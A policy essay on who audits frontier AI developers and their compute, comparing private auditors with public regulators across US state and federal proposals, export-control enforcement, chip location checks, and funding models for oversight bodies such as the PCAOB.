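AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the developer but not to the state. Ontario's private laboratories had the same arrangement with the towns that hired them before the Walkerton outbreak. IVOs must also report to the agency and the legislature every year, but these reports cover their methods, governance and funding, not their findings about particular developers.

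If someone reports an auditor for misconduct, the agency may investigate, strike the auditor off the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. The law protects audit employees who make such reports. But it does not require the agency to do back-checks, so a false audit may be discovered only if someone reports it.

The agency will need money even for this limited role. It estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The enacted law lets the agency charge registration fees up to its reasonable costs, but the legislature must appropriate the fee income before the agency can spend it. If the estimate still holds and 20 auditors register, each would have to pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year to cover the agency's costs. Small auditors could not afford that, and lower fees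 would leave the agency dependent on other public money.

### Compulsory audits

Illinois goes further than California by making audits compulsory. Its SB 315 requires large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, describes these audits. The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any important departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the reports, and the developer must publish a summary.

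The law requires each developer to write a safety framework and follow it, and the auditor checks that it has done so. An honest auditor may therefore have to give a favorable report to a company that follows a weak framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which suggests that they expected its requirements to be acceptable to them, though it doesn't show that the bill is weak.

At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under the draft, CAISSI, then still called CAISI, would license private auditors (IVOs), set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and receive their audit results. It could also suspend or revoke a licence and refer cases to the Attorney General. Large developers would have to engage a licensed IVO twice a year to judge whether their safety frameworks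 were adequate and whether they followed them.

The draft would also authorize $100 million for CAISSI, Transformer reports, but it would not require developers to follow their auditors' recommendations. By July, its sponsors had not introduced it as a bill, and it had lost the support of most Democrats over a provision overriding state AI laws. The sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. H.R. 9363, the CAISSI funding bill, does not include the licensing scheme. If Congress later added licensing without more money, CAISSI would have to supervise auditors with a budget meant for testing models.

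### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic said it would give independent evaluators access to its systems similar to what its employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026). An evaluator who works inside a company can notice things that never appear in a formal report, such as an abandoned test or a dispute between engineers.

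But access is not enough if the evaluator's findings stay inside the company, as Boeing's simulator result did. An embedded evaluator could do little if its contract barred it from reporting concerns to outsiders. Because the pledges are voluntary, a developer could also withdraw access after an unwelcome finding.

Anthropic had proposed a partial solution in June, in a framework for legislation that the Assembly committee quotes. Independent evaluators would see a developer's unredacted report on the risks of its models, then publish a review saying whether they disagreed with it and whether the redactions were appropriate. They could not reveal trade secrets, but would otherwise be largely free to criticize the developer. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding so that no evaluator depended on the company it was reviewing. Anthropic has an interest in shaping the rules it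 would have to follow, but its proposal was stricter than the accord it signed three months later.

Newsom's executive order asked the Government Operations Agency to consider requiring large developers to have embedded IVOs. Newsom presented the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. It recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

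The report also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would resemble the random assignment in Gujarat's reformed pollution audits. A surcharge on audit fees would fund CalCompute, a public computing project, rather than supervision of the auditors.

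None of these recommendations was law when Newsom released them, and legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, which argues for the plan, Wiblin says Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to follow through.

The table compares the main arrangements. Where a text does not settle who pays, the developer probably would.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the report | Who can punish a false report |
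|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer, by default | Probably the developer | Committee of the developer's board | Nobody, under the accord |
| California's 2026 laws | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Developer | The state can strike off the auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developer | Probably the developer | State officials; the public gets a summary | The Assembly committee's account mentions no specific penalty |
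| Federal draft | Developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | Probably the developer | CAISSI; the public gets combined findings | CAISSI can revoke the licence and refer the case to the Attorney General |
| California's recommendations | Possibly the state | Developer | State regulators | The state can revoke the licence |

### Auditors with very few clients

Losing a licence could be a severe penalty because the auditor might lose all its clients at once. But it deters an auditor less if the auditor has only a few clients to lose. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients that pay the same fees, and an honest bad report has a chance *q* of losing one of them. If the state detects a false report with probability *d*, and the auditor then loses every client, lying pays if

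q > d × n.

Suppose an auditor has a 50 percent chance of losing a client after an honest but unfavorable report. An auditor with 20 clients does better by telling the truth if the state detects more than 2.5 percent of false reports. The detection rate must exceed 10 percent for an auditor with five clients, and 50 percent for one that works full time inside a single company.

Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so many of its auditors will probably have closer to five clients than 20. Some may do other work they could keep after losing their licence, which would make the penalty even weaker. An evaluator that accepts no payment from developers has less to fear from them, but may still need their cooperation.

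Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers will keep working with them. An auditor gains little by admitting this in public, so the remark is more credible than a claim to be fully independent. But the remark is not evidence that METR or anyone else has softened a report.

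### The case for private auditors

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the main argument for private oversight in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They propose that the government set the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. These regulators would compete to find the best ways of achieving those outcomes. Hadfield later served on the panel of four experts who advised on California's recommendations.

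Private regulators could be faster than the government because they would not need new legislation each time the technology changed. In discussing the accord, the National Law Review similarly argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may remain useful longer than detailed rules about how to build a model. Private regulators could also pay enough to attract people whom a government testing body might lose to industry.

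Private auditors cannot yet offer these advantages on a large scale. Trade associations that opposed AB 1405 described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in delaying regulation, but California's timetable also allows the industry time to develop, as the register need not open until December 2027. CAISI, meanwhile, is already testing models. Public bodies can also hire skilled people. Transformer reports that the centre's technical staff, who include the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, are widely considered among the best in Washington.

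Access to information is another reason to use private auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Miles Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, argues that outsiders cannot properly verify a developer's safety claims without secure access to information the developer does not publish. Brundage leads an institute that promotes AI auditing, so he has a professional interest in the conclusion, but the point is hard to dispute. The need for access does not settle who should have it. Developers may trust a private auditor with their secrets more readily than a government. But an auditor that gets access by agreement can lose it, whereas the European Union's AI Office can demand access by law.

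The most persuasive argument for private auditors, given what happened to CAISSI in 2026, is that several auditors are harder for one person to control than a single body. White House officials needed only one instruction to stop the centre from publishing its assessments. If five independent auditors had been testing the same models, the officials would have had to stop all five from publishing.

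This protection depends on auditors having a right to publish. Under the accord, a developer could keep its auditor's findings private without any instruction from the White House. There may also be several auditors but only a few customers, who share an interest in lenient treatment. Even an auditor that works for several developers could lose much of its income if they all disliked its methods. The best protection against control by either the government or the industry is probably to have both public and private testers, each free to disagree openly with the other.

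### What the supervisor needs to know

Hadfield and Clark want the government to license private regulators, check whether they achieve the outcomes it has set, and withdraw the licences of those that fail. Without that supervision, companies could buy the most lenient oversight on offer, as New York's car owners could with emissions tests. The accord includes the proposal's private auditors but not its public supervisor.

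A supervisor needs considerable expertise of its own. Under SB 813, an organization that wants to become an IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Government Operations Agency decides whether it qualifies. Suppose an applicant proposes a multiple-choice test to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The official reviewing the application has to know whether a model could fail that test and still be dangerous. Otherwise, the agency may approve a poor auditor and give its reports undeserved authority.

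Back-checks need even more capacity. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. If each area needed a separate team of up to 12 people, as Stein and colleagues assumed, repeating a full audit could require as many as 48 people, more than CAISSI's 2026 budget would support.

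A small public body could instead pick one of the four areas at random after each audit and repeat only that part, which would need about 12 people at a time. A false report in one area would have a 25 percent chance of being rechecked. That might deter an auditor with several clients, provided that the repeat test usually revealed the falsehood.

AI tests may also be easier to repeat than pollution readings, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model for a second test. The public body would still need the copy that the auditor tested, the same settings and enough computing power. An audit of how a company is run would be harder to repeat, because employees may have left or may remember events differently.

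### Capacity lost and capacity never built

Ontario's government closed laboratories that had tested drinking water for years, but no American government has ever had a public body that audited frontier AI developers. CAISI, which tests models by agreement, is still operating. The third step in the claim about starved regulators, that their work is transferred to private providers, is therefore literally false for most of the work that private auditors are now taking on. Private auditors may even add checks where none existed.

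A government can also lack public capacity because it never built any, which is harder to notice than losing it. When a regulator loses capacity, inspectors resign, visits fall and former staff warn the press. If a government never hires inspectors, there are no earlier figures to compare with and no former staff to complain. The first sign may be a serious accident that a competent public body might have prevented.

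In July 2026, California's SB 813 still provided for a seven-member public commission to develop standards for AI audits. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to do this for every industry that uses AI. The enacted law drops the commission and gives narrower duties to the Government Operations Agency, with advice from working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety.

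The commission would have written standards, not tested models, so California did not abandon a public testing body. The successive versions of the bill don't show why legislators dropped the commission. Possible reasons include cost, the Chamber's objection and a wish to avoid a new bureaucracy. The change left the state with less expertise of its own for supervising private auditors than it would have had under the earlier bill.

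GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53, the transparency law California passed in 2025, relies on developers to design and disclose their safety practices, while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. An earlier version would have required an annual private audit and sent the results to the Attorney General. Because the enacted version lacks this requirement, it depends more on the state's own ability to check developers' claims, and a legal power alone does not provide that ability.

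Private auditing could make governments less likely to build their own capacity to audit AI developers. Legislators may decide the problem is already solved. Audit firms may hire the few people a public body would need. Officials who never carry out difficult tests will not learn how to judge them, a problem the FAA seems to have had with Boeing.

There is little direct evidence yet that any of this is happening in AI. Private auditing could also have the opposite effect, by training people who later work for the government and showing legislators that somebody needs to supervise the auditors. Governments do not have to choose between private auditors and public institutions. The federal draft would require private audits and also provide ten times CAISI's 2026 appropriation, and Britain has built a large public testing institute while private evaluators have continued to work.

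Without private auditors, the White House probably would not have built its own testing body in 2026, at least not an independent one with legal powers. Trump rejected calls for new rules, and his administration did not try to replace CAISSI's published assessments with those of another public body. The accord therefore probably did not displace a public regulator that was about to appear. It may still make one harder to create later, because companies could cite their auditors as proof that nobody else needs to check them.

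Building public capacity should be easier before American states come to depend on private AI auditors the way England depends on private firms to audit its councils. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, and California will not require auditors to register until 2029. Until then, a government can hire its own testers without breaking contracts or interrupting legally required audits.

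## Who would check computing power

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or compute, so someone has to check how much each developer used. Compute is easier to check than most things about a model because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. Inspectors can count the chips, only a few companies make them, and they use a lot of electricity. Governments also check compute to enforce export controls, such as the American rules that keep the most advanced chips out of China.

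Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, since better methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. An oversight body can use it to decide which models to test, but not to determine whether they are dangerous.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must assess and reduce the model's risks. A developer that wants to avoid these duties has a reason to underreport how many operations it used.

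### How a compute audit would work

A full compute audit has five steps:

1. Register the chips. The auditor uses sales and import records to list each chip's serial number and owner.
2. Confirm where the chips are, by visiting the data centre or by exchanging signals with them.
3. Read the usage records, which show which chips worked on which job and for how long.
4. Estimate the number of operations in the training run.
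5. Compare the estimate with what the developer declared.

Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they average 40 percent of that speed. The training run takes

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is about six times the EU threshold. The company, however, attributes only a tenth of this use to the training run and says that the rest went on experiments and on answering customers' queries. It declares 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP and falls below the threshold.

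| Step | What the auditor needs | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Register the chips | Sales and import records | 20,000 chips, as declared |
| Confirm their location | A site visit or location signals | All the chips are where they should be |
| Read the usage records | Job logs, and engineers who can interpret them | One training run used the whole cluster |
| Estimate the operations | The chips' speed and average utilization | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
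| Compare with the declaration | The declared figure, and power to demand an explanation | The company declared a tenth of the true amount |

The auditor needs the usage records to show that the declaration is false. Without them, the auditor could still calculate that the cluster performed about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, but could not show that they all belonged to one model.

Errors in the other inputs matter much less. If the auditor wrongly assumed that the chips averaged 20 percent of their top speed, the estimate would still be 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips would have to average less than about 6.4 percent of their top speed for 90 days of the whole cluster's work to stay under the threshold. But the company stays under it if it can attribute less than about 16 percent of the cluster's work to the run.

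Some disputes about which compute to attribute to a model will be honest. The AI Act's preamble counts the main training run and the compute used to fine-tune the model and generate artificial training data for it. Engineers might reasonably disagree about whether a failed experiment helped to produce the final model. The auditor therefore needs both access to the logs and a clear rule about what to count.

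A dishonest company could also relabel jobs in its logs. The auditor could not check all of the roughly 43 million chip-hours one by one, but could pick some at random and compare the logs with other evidence. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working together, which should leave traces in the network traffic and electricity use. It also produces saved copies of the unfinished model. The auditor could briefly restart training from one copy and see whether the result matched the company's records.

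The model itself provides another check. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. To defend its declared figure, the company would have to claim that it trained the model on only about 2 trillion tokens, which someone who could see the training data would know was false.

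These checks require engineers who have run large clusters, and export inspectors who count servers would not usually have the skills. The checks also require access to logs and models that the company considers its most valuable secrets. An oversight body would need a legal right to that access, secure equipment for examining the evidence, and permission to interview the people who ran the training.

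### The nearest public bodies

No government appears to have a public body dedicated to auditing compute. In the EU, the Commission can demand documents and access to a model, but its AI Office needs enough skilled staff to use them. The process also normally starts with the developer's own estimate of its compute, and a developer that keeps its estimate below the threshold does not notify the Commission.

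The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, has more experience with physical inspection. It does parts of the first two steps. In fiscal 2025, it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. The checks examine who is using exported goods and why, and they cover many goods besides AI chips. Officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of the checks.

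The Bureau had 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If 12 people did all those checks, each averaged about 135 a year, or more than one every two working days. An officer working at that pace may have time to count servers but hardly to examine three months of usage records. Only one officer was responsible for Australia and all of South-East Asia, a region central to chip smuggling, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*.

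But the Bureau's budget has risen, which counts against the claim that governments underfund regulators and hand their work to industry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. The 2025 figure below is derived from Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), and the 2026 figure comes from Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

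| Fiscal year | Amount for the Bureau | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $191 million | Enacted |
| 2026 | $235 million | Enacted |
| 2027, Senate draft | $414.2 million | Not enacted |
| 2027, administration's request and House bill | $450 million | Not enacted |

The administration had asked for about $303 million for 2026. Congress gave the Bureau less than that, but still 23 percent more than the year before. For 2027, the Senate draft would raise the Bureau's budget by 76 percent and the House bill by 91 percent. Few regulators have such support from both parties. In *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, their summary of the House bill, the House Appropriations Committee Democrats criticize cuts to many other agencies but not the Bureau's increase.

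Even with a larger budget, the Bureau may still have too few staff. Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. He runs the Bureau and was asking for money, so he had a reason to emphasize the shortage, but the Heritage Foundation also describes the Bureau as understaffed. The 2027 request would increase the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and its officials abroad from 25 to 65. It would also add 38 positions, including engineers and technical experts, to the unit that handles licences.

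The request includes $20 million for the investigations behind the president's tariffs, so not all the new money would go towards checking chips. The increase will not come soon either. The government's temporary funding ran until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), and Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another extension was the most likely outcome. The Bureau may therefore have to wait until February or March to learn whether it can hire hundreds of people.

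The delay arose because Congress has yet to agree on most of the government's budget, and there is little sign that anyone is trying to weaken the Bureau. Even so, private companies are taking on more of the checking, mainly because they already have the information.

### Location checks by chip makers

A chip maker knows which chips it sold and to whom, and it can build in features that help locate them. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for exported advanced AI chips, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them to a country such as China. It would also require chip makers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee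 passed it in March 2026.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act is likely to become law.

The committee's version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose the mechanism, with options including site inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text called for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but the objection is reasonable. It applies even more to inspections of how chips are used. The cluster in the example would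 cross the EU threshold in about two weeks, so an inspector who came on a fixed date once a year could easily miss the whole run.

Timing a signal can show roughly where a chip is, because data cannot travel faster than light. In optical fibre, it covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives the reply four milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in China. A slow reply is less informative, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The check fails if another computer can answer in the chip's place, so each chip needs a secret key that nobody can copy.

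In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the bill and had nothing in writing to support his account. Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

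Nvidia's next move made Foster's account more credible. On 30 November, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates where chips are from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips, enough for five clusters like the one in the example.

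Under this arrangement, the chip maker collects the evidence that the Bureau's inspectors will use. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software sends its data to a service run by Nvidia, and that the company had not explained how it would verify locations during government audits. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

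A chip maker has a conflict of interest because it may lose sales if it reports a customer. Suppose a customer with missing chips plans to buy another 20,000 at $30,000 each, for a total of $600 million. If half of that is profit, an honest report costs the chip maker $300 million. Kessler cites a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over illegal shipments of chip-making equipment. A fine of that size would not deter the chip maker from keeping quiet, even if the government were certain to find out.

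A chip maker has other reasons to be honest, including the risk of criminal charges and of a complete ban on sales to some countries. Nvidia announced its new requirement just before its chief executive had to answer questions in Congress about the company's compliance with export controls. Such political pressure can work for a while, but the Bureau would still need its own inspectors to find chips that the software failed to detect or that Nvidia chose not to report.

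Even perfect location data would not reveal the false declaration in the example, because all 20,000 chips were in the right building. The chip maker knows where its chips are but not necessarily who is renting them or what the renters are training.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies know who rents their chips, how many they rent and for how long. In 2024, Lennart Heim and co-authors argued that this made the companies useful intermediaries for regulators, much as banks help governments detect money laundering by checking their customers.

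The United States adopted a version of this idea in November 2026 through a Bureau rule on remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data centre over a network. The Bureau had previously said that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

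Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing capacity to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips can work. This equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

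If each of those chips can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 percent utilization, 750 of them would take about 386 days to reach the EU threshold. The American limit is therefore strict by comparison, but it restricts how much capacity a customer can rent, while the EU counts the operations that go into a particular model. A cloud company can check from its contracts whether a customer is within the American limit, without looking at what the customer is training.

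The rule relies heavily on checks by private companies. Exporters must keep records of how data centres check their customers' ownership, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). American companies that receive chips in five countries with a high risk of diversion do not need a licence but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Public officials may therefore see a problem only if one of these companies records it.

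A cloud company that turns away a customer loses income. A customer that wants to avoid questions can look for a more lenient cloud company, as New York drivers could look for a lenient garage. The rule counters this by making the chip supplier responsible too. A data centre that will not say who its customers are may be unable to buy more chips, which could cost it more than losing one customer.

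Customers can also stay below the limit by splitting their rentals among providers. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, but a company that rents 700 chips from each of four unconnected providers would be below the limit at each one while using 2,800 chips. Each provider could check its customer honestly and still miss the total, because calculating it requires records from all four. A public body is well suited to this work, which needs data analysts more than inspectors.

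The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The Bureau had also supported a bill to expand its legal authority over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not give it enough. If a court agreed, the Bureau could lose this power regardless of its budget.

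Other governments may collect some of the missing information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports. The import figures would help to register chips. Electricity use would show whether a cluster was busy, but not which model it was training.

Customer checks do not work when a developer trains models in its own data centres, as Google and Meta do, because the cloud provider would be checking itself.

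### Self-reporting by developers

A developer has the best information because it knows how large its model is, how much data it used and which jobs contributed to the result. It could produce an accurate figure at little cost, whereas an outside auditor would have to reconstruct it from logs. Self-reporting is also the only one of the three private methods that covers a developer's own data centres.

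Self-reporting also has the most direct conflict of interest, since a developer's own figure decides whether that developer faces extra duties. Walkerton's water operators entered false chlorine readings for more than 20 years, although they stood to gain little. A developer near the threshold might save months of work by attributing some of its compute to something else.

The largest developers are probably less tempted to understate their computing power. A company would find it hard to claim that its most capable model took less compute than the threshold when rivals needed many times more for similar results. The doubtful cases are more likely to be models only slightly above 10^25 FLOP, where a small change in what counts as training determines whether the model exceeds the threshold. A public auditor with few staff could concentrate on those and check a few other declarations at random.

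Such an auditor could register the chips from a chip maker's sales records, estimate how long they were in use from a cloud company's bills, and attribute the work using the developer's logs, without repeating every step. To go unnoticed, a false declaration would then have to match other companies' records. This would be an advantage over the audits in Gujarat, where a single auditor produced all the evidence. But this approach requires a public body with the right to collect the records and the skill to notice when they conflict.

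### Checks across borders

An international agreement to limit AI training would need similar checks, but these would be harder to arrange because governments do not trust one another. American officials cannot enter a Chinese data centre without permission, and neither government is likely to accept the other's word about how much compute its companies have used.

The inspectors themselves might not cost much. Suppose an agreement covered 200 large data centres, and four inspectors spent two weeks at each of them twice a year. That would take 3,200 weeks of work a year, or 80 inspectors if each spent 40 weeks a year on site. The Bureau's 2027 request comes to about $450,000 for each position in its enforcement unit. At that rate, 80 inspectors would cost $36 million a year, less than a third of what the unit received in 2026. Analysts, secure equipment and the search for undeclared data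 centres would add to the cost, perhaps substantially.

Access is likely to be the greater obstacle. Foreign inspectors would need to read the usage records to expose a false declaration, but this would bring them close to a country's most valuable AI models. Governments might accept inspectors who only counted chips and confirmed their locations.

An agreement could avoid that limitation by restricting the number of chips in a cluster instead of the operations in a training run. At the speeds in the example, about 3,200 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so inspectors could enforce a limit of that size by counting chips. But the limit would also apply to large clusters used only to answer customers' queries. And a developer could still exceed 10^25 FLOP by training for longer, since 3,200 chips running for a year could perform 4 × 10^25 operations.

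## Funding rules that keep oversight in public hands

Two oversight bodies with the same budget can face very different risks of losing it, so it helps to ask of any funding rule who can cut the money and how quickly.

An annual appropriation is easy to cut because the oversight body must request it again every year. In its fiscal 2027 budget proposal, the White House asked Congress to cut 85 staff and nearly $22 million from the inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*. The budget of the department, which the office investigates, would rise by 5.7 percent. Funding can also stop without a decision to cut it. Lapses in appropriations restricted the office's work for much of the previous six months, and it failed to publish its last two semiannual reports, although the department's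 secretary, who must sign them off, may also have delayed them. The proposal would end some of the office's contracts and give the work to its remaining employees, so a cut can also move work away from private firms.

A legislature can instead promise money for several years at once. Suppose a body receives £100 million a year, and a government that wants to halve the body's budget wins a four-year term. With annual budgets, the government might need a year to pass its first cut, and would then cut £50 million in each of the other three years, £150 million in total. If the body's funding is already fixed for the first three years of the term, the government can cut only £50 million, in its final year.

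But legislators can change a settlement before it ends. *Amendment to the Committee Print* (Hill, 2025) proposed in April 2025 that Congress take back the unspent money that a 2022 law had set aside for improving rented housing. A fixed settlement can also become too small if the regulated industry grows quickly.

A levy doesn't compete with schools and hospitals for public money, and it can continue until someone changes the law. Fees for service are less suitable for inspections, because firms won't request unannounced ones. Funding from outside the annual budget also offers little protection against a regulator's own head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has such funding, but its director requested none.

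| Source of money | Who can cut it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature; the executive may also hold money back | At the next budget, or at once if funding lapses |
| Multi-year settlement | The legislature | When the settlement ends, or sooner by a new law |
| Levy fixed in law | The legislature | Only by a new law |
| Levy that needs annual approval | Whoever approves it | Within a year |
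| Fee for service | Customers who stop using the service | At any time |
| Voluntary dues | The firms under oversight | At any time |

American accounting has tried both voluntary dues and a levy that needs annual approval.

### The board that accountants paid for

From 1977 to 2002, the Public Oversight Board, a private body, oversaw the American accounting profession's self-regulation. Accounting firms reviewed one another's quality controls every three years, and the board monitored these reviews. About 1,200 firms belonged to the SEC Practice Section, part of the accountants' professional association, and audited some 17,000 public companies. The firms' dues paid for the board. According to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), its power to set its own budget helped assure its independence.

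That power was of little use if the firms refused to pay. In 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted the board to review whether the largest accounting firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients. On 3 May, the Practice Section's director, Brumbeloe (2000), wrote to the board that the section would not pay any invoice that included charges for these reviews until the parties had decided that the reviews would take place and had agreed on a work plan.

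The letter did not affect the rest of the board's funding. An inspector that needs the inspected firm's agreement to its plan cannot easily look where the firm doesn't want it to, though a customer might reasonably want to agree on a plan before paying for it. The five largest firms later agreed with the SEC that the board should do narrower reviews, but twenty-one months after that, the board still had not been able to carry them out.

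The refusal to pay was one of several reasons the board closed. In January 2002, after the energy company Enron had collapsed, SEC chairman Harvey Pitt announced a plan for a new oversight system. The SEC had discussed the plan with the profession but not with the board. Three days after the announcement, the board voted to disband, and it closed on 1 May. It gave Pitt's announcement as the immediate reason, and also cited the withheld money, the failed reviews and a long dispute with the profession over the board's charter.

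Before closing, the board recommended a successor that would use its own employees to inspect the largest audit firms. For smaller firms, the successor would choose and pay the reviewers, much as the researchers in Gujarat later did with pollution auditors. Fees on public companies would fund the successor, so that its money would be "beyond the reach of the profession".

### A levy that the firms cannot withhold

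Congress followed the funding advice fairly closely. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers and inspects audit firms, sets auditing standards and disciplines auditors. Most of its money comes from a levy on public companies and securities brokers and dealers, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*. Audit firms do not pay this levy, so they cannot withhold it if they dislike an inspection.

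The government still has strong control over the PCAOB's funding. The SEC must approve the PCAOB's budget and levy every year, as the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) explains. The White House budget office also applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, although the levy does not come from general taxation. The cut withheld $20.6 million for 2026, but $22.8 million withheld in 2025 became available at the same time, so the rule did little harm that year. The levy protected the PCAOB from the lapse in federal funding in autumn 2025, which only delayed the SEC's comments on the PCAOB's next budget.

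By then the PCAOB had survived an attempt to abolish it. Hill's amendment would have closed the board and taken back the housing money. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plan would have transferred the board's budget and functions to the SEC within a year. The House passed it as part of a larger bill on 22 May 2025, by 215 votes to 214, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*.

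Senate Republicans went further in their own draft. It would have given the SEC the audit board's work but stopped the SEC from raising fees to pay for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees* (2025).

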